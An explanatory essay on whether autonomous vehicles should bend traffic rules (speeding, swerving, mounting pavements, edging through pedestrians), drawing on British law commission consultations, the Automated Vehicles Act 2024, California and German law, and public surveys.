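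Even a numerical rule, such as a speed limit, leaves room for interpretation. The commissions describe an American experiment in which a person drove for just over an hour, trying to keep to the speed limit, and 52 programmers wrote code to count the violations. Their totals ranged from 0 to 932, partly because some had instructions to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. They also disagreed about tolerances and about when one offence ends and the next begins.

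A slower car might not need the exception. At 20 mph the same AV stops in about 10 metres, well short of the child. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research agency, thought swerving would very rarely be the best response in a 30 mph area, and argued that a ban on swerving would reassure people on the pavement. These are good reasons to leave the exception out of an early AV's software, as long as the car slows down where children might step out.

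### Authority, consent and scale

Opponents of rule-bending argue first that companies have no authority to decide which traffic rules their cars follow. Legislatures and local authorities set those rules, and voters can replace the people who run these bodies. A company that programs thousands of cars to ignore a rule has in effect repealed it for those cars.

Human drivers have no such authority either, but each decides for only one car, and a court can ask that person for reasons. The objection is strongest against departures from clear rules. It can't apply to every judgement about the law, because a developer has to turn the law's vague terms into numbers. It also no longer applies if a public body approves the exception, even though the car drives the same way. Singapore's transport authority moved in this direction in 2019, when it published guidance that ranks road rules, with safety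 first and traffic flow second, and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

Ranked rulebooks would let engineers build such exceptions, but the ranking itself needs a source of authority, as NuTonomy's engineers acknowledged.

The objection from consent applies mainly to speeding. On a three-mile trip, an AV that drives at 35 mph instead of 30 saves its passenger 51 seconds. People crossing the road gain nothing and face a greater risk of death if it hits them, without having agreed to it. Defenders of speeding can answer that all traffic imposes risks on people who didn't agree to them individually. That is true, but a speed limit is the nearest thing a community has to a collective decision about how much risk to accept, and a speeding AV goes beyond it. The objection has little force against crossing a painted line on a plainly empty road, because nobody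 else bears any extra risk.

A fleet also repeats one judgement many times. Suppose software wrongly judges a departure from a traffic rule to be safe once in a million attempts. A human driver with the same error rate who made that departure ten times a day would average about 270 years between errors. A fleet of 4,000 AVs that each made it 50 times a day would average one error every five days.

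The risk per attempt is the same in both cases, so these numbers alone don't show that the fleet is more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces. But the fleet's errors all have one cause and continue until somebody finds it, as happened when Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin. A large enough fleet could also change local driving customs. On the other hand, an advantage of uniform software is that a regulator can examine its judgement once and have the company correct it in every car. Scale is therefore a good reason to review exceptions to traffic rules before a company uses them, but a weaker reason to ban them all.

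### Making human drivers more like robots

Most people in this debate ask how far AVs should adapt to human drivers. Some ethicists think this leaves out two other ways to make mixed traffic work.

One option is to leave some decisions about bending traffic rules to a person. The Metropolitan Police told the commissions that an AV should always obey the law and that any deviation is a matter for the human in the car. An empty robotaxi has no such person, so a remote assistant can decide instead, but assistants also make mistakes, as one did with a school bus in Austin.

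The other option is to make human driving more like robotic driving. The ethicists argue that neither side should conform to the other's illegal or immoral driving. If AVs keep to the speed limit and people don't, governments could require speed limiters in human-driven cars instead of having AVs programmed to speed. Alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car, would bring people closer to an AV's constant alertness, and collision warnings would help them notice hazards as early as an AV does.

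Critics will say that requiring speed limiters takes away drivers' freedom, as a Canadian truck driver argued in court after being ordered to use one. They may also object that dignity requires letting people apply the law to themselves instead of having a machine enforce it. The ethicists reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do so. On dignity, they answer that drivers would still have many other rules to apply themselves, and that protection from being killed is also part of a dignified life. They add that if AVs prove much safer, people who go on driving will have a duty to take extra precautions.

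Putting speed limiters in human-driven cars is a good answer to the claim that AVs must speed to fit in. The European Union already has a mild version of this policy. All new cars sold there from July 2024 must have a system that warns drivers about speeding or holds the car back, though drivers can override it. The proposal does much less for the other problems of mixed traffic. A limiter doesn't help two drivers decide who goes first at an unsigned crossing, and no device will make people's hand signals less ambiguous. Extending the idea to pedestrians, for example with wearable alarms, would also put the burden of adjusting on people who didn't choose to bring AVs onto the street.

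### Britain's three questions

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission received 178 responses to the 2018 paper, from developers, lawyers, insurers, safety groups, individuals and others. The table shows the split among those who discussed the three questions. The commissions didn't give separate counts of opponents for each reason to mount the pavement.

| Should an AV ever do this? | Responses | In favour | Opposed |
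|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 (56%) | Not given |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 (52%) | Not given |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 (37%) | Not given |
| Exceed the speed limit within the police margin | 123 | About 60 | About 60 |
| Edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury | 125 | About 30 | About 60 |

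Most supporters of letting AVs mount the pavement argued that an AV should have the same options as a human driver, though several would allow this only at low speed. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warned of gridlock if AVs could never mount the kerb to let traffic through. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed any sudden manoeuvre onto a pavement but accepted a slow one to let an ambulance pass. Volvo suggested that an AV should mount the pavement only if its developer had designed it to resolve conflicts with pedestrians. Support fell as the reason shifted from safety towards convenience.

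Those who would allow AVs to speed cited the need to escape danger, keep up with traffic and avoid sharp braking where the limit drops. The last reason is weak because an AV with an accurate map can start slowing before it reaches the sign. Transport Canada argued that differences in speed contribute to crashes, but crash data from city streets give this little support. Among the opponents, Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any margin above the limit would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers. PACTS could not see how a manufacturer that had deliberately programmed a car to speed would escape liability for a collision.

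The idea of autonomous vehicles (AVs) edging through pedestrians shocked many people. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, said it showed how far cars dominate transport policy, and others feared for people who are blind, deaf or unable to move away quickly. Charles Fox, who worked on the Sequential Chicken model, supported the idea most strongly, arguing from that model that an AV must pose a credible threat to make progress. Wayve, a British self-driving company, also expected some edging to be necessary in most city centres.

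The two sides may be closer than they appear from the numbers. In the question, a pedestrian who stayed put would face "some chance of being injured". Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished this from creeping forward to encourage people to give way, and Deafblind UK would accept edging only if the car always stopped before touching anyone. An AV that creeps forward and reliably stops short could satisfy both, although people who know it will stop can still stand in its way. Some firms wanted to make obstructing an AV a crime. In 2018, the commissions had written that restricting pedestrians to compensate for AVs' shortcomings did not then appear justified.

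In 2019 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission didn't set a rule on any of the three questions. They concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation, but that regulators could set broad principles and discuss difficult cases with developers. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended a government forum on how road rules should apply to AVs. Of the 75 people and organisations that had commented on this idea, 71 supported it. The forum would advise governments but couldn't change the rules itself.

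Mobileye disagreed about the digital code, telling the commissions that its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model could provide the basis for one and that AVs should be free to depart from road rules when this is safe and avoids a collision. The commissions' approach deals with the objection from authority, because public bodies would hear the arguments in public. But it is slow, and developers still have to program how their vehicles treat the rules while the forum deliberates.

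### The law at the end of 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". A vehicle travels legally under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so perfect obedience isn't required.

The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), the government proposed setting the standard at that level and no higher. This is more demanding than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the draft contained ten principles and the consultation ran until 9 September.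 The full system is due by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents.

The "careful and competent driver" standard doesn't settle whether AVs should adapt to other drivers. People who responded to the government's call for evidence said that such a driver obeys all traffic laws, anticipates what others will do and communicates well with them. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists both compliance with traffic rules and predictable behaviour among the subjects of the draft principles. Where most people break a rule, an AV may have to choose between complying and being predictable. The standard is clearest on speeding, because a careful driver wouldn't speed to please the driver behind. It is less clear whether a careful driver would wait ten minutes behind a delivery van rather than break a rule to pass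 it.

Under the commissions' scheme, police would refer an AV's suspected offence to a regulator, which would ask the company how it happened before deciding whether to impose a sanction. Sanctions could range from a warning to suspension of the vehicle's authorisation, and the regulator could also recommend withdrawing the authorisation. The regulator could therefore distinguish a sensible swerve from programmed speeding, and could order a correction for the whole fleet.

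California has changed its law since officers in San Bruno found they couldn't ticket a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice gives the department a record of violations to consider when it decides whether to restrict a company's permit, but it isn't a fine. The state's 2018 rules for deploying AVs had asked manufacturers to certify that their vehicles would obey traffic law except where breaking it was necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. That exception covers swerving to avoid a child, but not speeding to keep up with traffic.

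The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they are in. A broader UN regulation, which the Department for Transport expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it, would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

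Germany's 2021 law requires an AV to stop safely if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The AV can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This keeps a person responsible each time the AV breaks a rule, but it would be far too slow when the AV must break one to avoid a child in the road. It could also create a queue for remote help like the one that left Waymo's cars standing at traffic lights that had lost power.

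### What passengers, other road users and experts want

The most direct survey on rule-bending comes from the RAC, a British motoring organisation, which asked 2,201 motorists in January 2019 about AVs exceeding the speed limit within the margin police allow. Support was 68% if this kept traffic flowing, 75% if it prevented sharp braking at a lower limit, and 85% if it served safety, for example by getting past another vehicle quickly to avoid a collision.

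These figures probably overstate the support for speeding. Each question gave a good reason for speeding and assumed that speeding would work, which experts dispute. The RAC also surveyed motorists, who might ride in the car or follow it, rather than people crossing in front of it.

A much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland came closer to that second group. In it, 28 people (80% of those who answered) said AVs should never mount the pavement. One asked whether the car could tell if children, elderly people or disabled people had time to get out of its way. The two polls asked about different manoeuvres, so they can't show exactly how much people's position in traffic affects their opinion. But they fit the accounts from San Francisco, where a frequent passenger welcomed Waymo's assertive driving and a man in a crosswalk was taken aback by it.

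People can also want an AV to behave differently when they are the ones riding in it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that Americans approved of AVs that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. Such dilemmas hardly ever arise on real roads, but the finding gives regulators a reason not to let customers' preferences decide how an AV treats people outside it.

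The British government has also asked the public about its general standard of "careful and competent" driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports on six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely in terms of crash statistics. A survey by DG Cities, a research consultancy, found that raising the safety standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support for AVs.

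Specialists are no more united. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% didn't. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to the later call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought that comparing AVs with human drivers set too low a standard, and a few wanted more democratic scrutiny. In the consultation paper, the department also mentions one respondent who feared that a higher standard would make AVs so cautious that human drivers would become more aggressive around them.

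Consultations attract people with a stake in the result, so their percentages don't measure expert opinion as a whole, and the reasons respondents gave are more informative. On speeding, academics and safety groups argued most forcefully for obeying the limit, while insurers, transport operators and engineering firms were among those who supported allowing a margin above it. None of these supporters wanted AVs to drive much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.
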